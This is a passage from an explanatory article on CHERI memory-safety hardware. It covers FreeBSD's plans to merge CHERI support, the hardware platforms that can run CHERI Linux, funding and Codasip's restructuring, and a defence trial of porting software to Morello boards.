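FreeBSD's developers are already merging the CheriBSD work, and aim to ship FreeBSD 16 with CHERI support. Davis, who leads CheriBSD's development, gives this schedule for producing the patches:

| Period | Work |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | Purecap kernel |
| April to September 2026 | Purecap programs |
| October 2026 to February 2027 | Library compartments |
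| March to June 2027 | Heap temporal safety for programs |

At the end of January 2026, with two months left for the first stage, the team had a kernel that compiled but was untested and lacked some functions. The team was splitting the largest patch, which covers virtual memory and starting new processes, into pieces small enough to review. In September 2026, Davis told a BSD conference that the goal for FreeBSD 16 had not changed.

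FreeBSD first merged changes that it could use with or without CHERI. The team replaced hard-coded sizes with calculated ones and switched to compiler functions for aligning pointers. It also added integer types, including one that normally has 64 bits but is wider where needed to hold a pointer. Reviewers can judge such patches without knowing much about capabilities, and each one makes the remaining CHERI patch smaller. Linux developers could do the same, and Arm's `__user` fixes were a small start.

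FreeBSD has several advantages that Linux lacks. Davis credits its strong framework for running programs built for other ABIs, where the team put the code that supports ordinary 64-bit programs. The team still had to add more than 100 functions between the system calls and the code that implements them.

The CHERI team also includes longstanding members of the FreeBSD project. Davis has had commit rights since 2001 and has served four terms on the core team, the elected group that runs the project. Frascino and Shaw came to Linux as outsiders on this question and had to persuade separate maintainers for each part of the kernel. CheriBSD's developers have also had well over a decade to find out which ideas work, and they are leaving the less mature ones out of the merge, such as a scheme that puts several processes in one address space.

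The FreeBSD and Linux efforts differ most clearly over Morello, which is a prototype. Davis's team wants FreeBSD to support both RV64Y and Morello because Morello boards exist today and can run large programs such as web browsers. Linux's arm64 maintainers treated Morello's prototype status as a reason to wait.

### Hardware that can run it

Four platforms are relevant to CHERI Linux, and only Morello exists as a finished chip:

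| Platform | Form | State of Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Morello | Silicon on a development board | Boots Arm's hybrid kernel |
| Codasip X730 | Design for licence, running on an FPGA | Boots Codasip's purecap kernel |
| CVA6-CHERI | Open-source design, running on an FPGA | Boots CHERI Linux |
| CHERI-Mocha | Open-source design, in simulation or on an FPGA | Linux-capable processor |

None of these is server hardware. Morello comes closest, but it has too few cores and too little memory for most server work. Morello boards are also in limited supply, and *Progress of the Alliance* (Eftimakis, 2026) says that the CHERI Alliance now allocates them on request. Developers without a board can use the one that The Capable Hub has connected to its test system, which builds Morello Linux, writes it to the board and checks that it boots to a prompt.

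An FPGA is useful for testing software but runs far more slowly than a finished chip. Codasip sells an FPGA development kit called Codasip Prime. The CHERI Alliance named the X730 as one of the first two products in its certification scheme. The scheme checks that a product implements CHERI and is compatible with other CHERI products, but Eftimakis stresses that it is not a security assessment.

CVA6-CHERI runs on the Genesys 2 FPGA board. According to the CHERI Alliance (2026), Capabilities Limited planned to show it stopping typical C and C++ memory bugs under CheriBSD, CHERI Linux and CHERI-seL4 at the Embedded World 2026 trade fair.

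CHERI-Mocha adds peripherals to the same processor, CVA6-CHERI, to form a secure enclave, a protected subsystem that a company could build into a larger chip. lowRISC (2026), a Cambridge organisation that develops open-source chips, released the first version on 26 March 2026. lowRISC intends the release for evaluating CHERI with a full operating system, but does not report a CHERI Linux boot. It still had to add features and finish formal verification, and was looking for partners to manufacture either CHERI-Mocha or the processor alone.

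Commercial CHERI hardware is starting with much smaller devices. SCI Semiconductor's ICENI, which Anderson listed for sale in 2026, is a 32-bit chip for embedded products. It uses CHERIoT, a version of CHERI with its own small operating system, and is not meant for Linux.

In early 2026, Davis wrote that several RV64Y designs were nearly ready for tape-out, when a finished design is sent to the factory. But he expected the first ones able to run a full operating system to be low-end, perhaps too small to run the Clang compiler comfortably. Such a chip would be valuable for testing CHERI Linux on real silicon, but of little use for predicting how CHERI performs in a server with dozens of cores, where shared caches and memory bandwidth matter far more.

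### Who pays and who does the work

Public money, mostly British, pays for much of the work on CHERI. The UK's Digital Security by Design programme, which began in 2019, funded Morello. In June 2025, the UK government included CHERI in the digital part of its industrial strategy, as the University of Cambridge notes. The government's science and technology department and its innovation agency, Innovate UK, also support the FreeBSD merge and the project behind CHERI-Mocha, which has funding until 2028. CheriBSD has long relied on DARPA funding.

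UK Research and Innovation, the public body that includes Innovate UK, funds the Capable Hub. The Hub started in November 2025 with the stated aim of bringing open-source CHERI software closer to upstream. Two Linux engineering companies, The Good Penguin and BayLibre, supply its engineers, whose number was due to rise to eight. Murray said in March 2026 that the funding would continue. Eight people can keep a compiler and a distribution up to date, but that is a small team for a kernel port that also has to follow each new Linux release.

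Industry funds the CHERI Alliance, which coordinates the work and hosts the shared code, while its members do most of the engineering. In March 2026 its board included people from Codasip, Google, lowRISC, Cambridge and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Google has a larger role in the standard than in Linux. Richardson, who wrote the LLVM patch, was elected chair of RISC-V International's special interest group for CHERI in February 2026.

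#### Codasip's change of course

Codasip is the most important company for CHERI Linux, and its position has changed the most. Codasip (2025) announced in July that it was looking for a buyer. It had won more than €119 million in grants and equity funding from European and national bodies, but had not yet received most of it. The sale of the whole company did not go through, and in April 2026 Codasip said it would instead sell its low-end processor business and concentrate on CHERI.

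Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) reports that the US chip maker onsemi has completed the purchase. The deal covered 27 of Codasip's roughly 260 employees and a licence to its processor design software, which Codasip still owns. Jon Peddie Research took the April announcement as a sign that no one had offered acceptable terms for the whole company. Codasip calls the deal a sensible restructuring.

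This helps CHERI Linux because Codasip now needs a working operating system to sell its main product. It is also a risk, because Codasip's engineers did most of the work on the purecap kernel and their employer now depends on a market that barely exists. The source code is public, so others could take it over, but Codasip is also one of the three companies on The Capable Hub's board.

Codasip is shifting its plans towards the kind of hardware a server would need. Its chief executive, Ron Black, says in the CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI* that the company now puts most of its effort into mid-range and high-performance processors that can reorder instructions. Codasip also intends to sell complete chips and FPGAs, because customers in defence and critical infrastructure prefer physical products.

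Arm has not moved CHERI from Morello into its commercial processors, so operators of Arm servers have no CHERI option.

### What fifteen defence teams ran into

Black expects defence to be the first commercial adopter. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has tested how ready CHERI is for defence use. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes a 12-month trial in which 15 teams from industry and universities ported software to Morello boards. The software included a smart camera, drone libraries and a web stack. Eleven teams used CheriBSD, three used no conventional operating system, and only one used Linux.

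Faily aimed to break a deadlock between software suppliers, who want evidence that moving to new hardware will be worthwhile, and hardware suppliers, who want evidence of a market. Each kind of evidence is hard to get without the other.

From the teams' final reports, Faily identified six obstacles:

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | One team could not install a Python package because no one had ported NumPy and SciPy to CheriBSD |
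| Scarce knowledge | Instructions were out of date, or assumed CheriBSD in one place and Linux in another |
| Missing tools | One team could only debug compartments by printing messages |
| Performance | A remote procedure call framework at times lost 35% of its throughput |
| Unstable platform | Some CheriBSD drivers crashed the kernel |
| Technical debt | Old code and build tools relied on the size of a pointer |

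The team that used Linux ran into the last problem with the build tool CMake, which uses pointer size to decide whether a machine is 32-bit or 64-bit. The 128-bit pointers matched neither. Yet the port itself was small. One library of 216,650 lines needed 10 lines to set up the compiler and 39 changed lines for the library and its examples. Faily warns that such counts understate the effort, because finding the lines can take far longer than changing them.

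The teams also reported that CHERI's tools found memory bugs that other tools missed, and that code quality generally improved. One team thought software was worth testing on Morello even if the finished product would run on an ordinary processor.

The study is better evidence about developers' experience than about security or speed. Faily coded the reports alone, and used no numerical measures of adoption because the projects differed so much. No team set out specifically to make its product secure, and most tested whether the software worked rather than whether it resisted attack. The teams could not tell whether the slowdowns came from CHERI, from the prototype or from mistakes in their own ports. Some obstacles have since shrunk. The Capable Hub now publishes a map of CHERI software and a guide to building the Linux kernel, which would have answered some of the teams' complaints about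 documentation.

The lack of certification evidence will be harder to fix. Aviation software, for example, has to meet DO-178C, which requires documented requirements, designs and test plans. The open-source projects on which CHERI depends generally do not produce these. Unexplained crashes on the Morello board further weakened the case for certification. A supplier would need evidence for the operating system and libraries beneath its own code as well as for the code itself, so better documentation of the port would not be enough.
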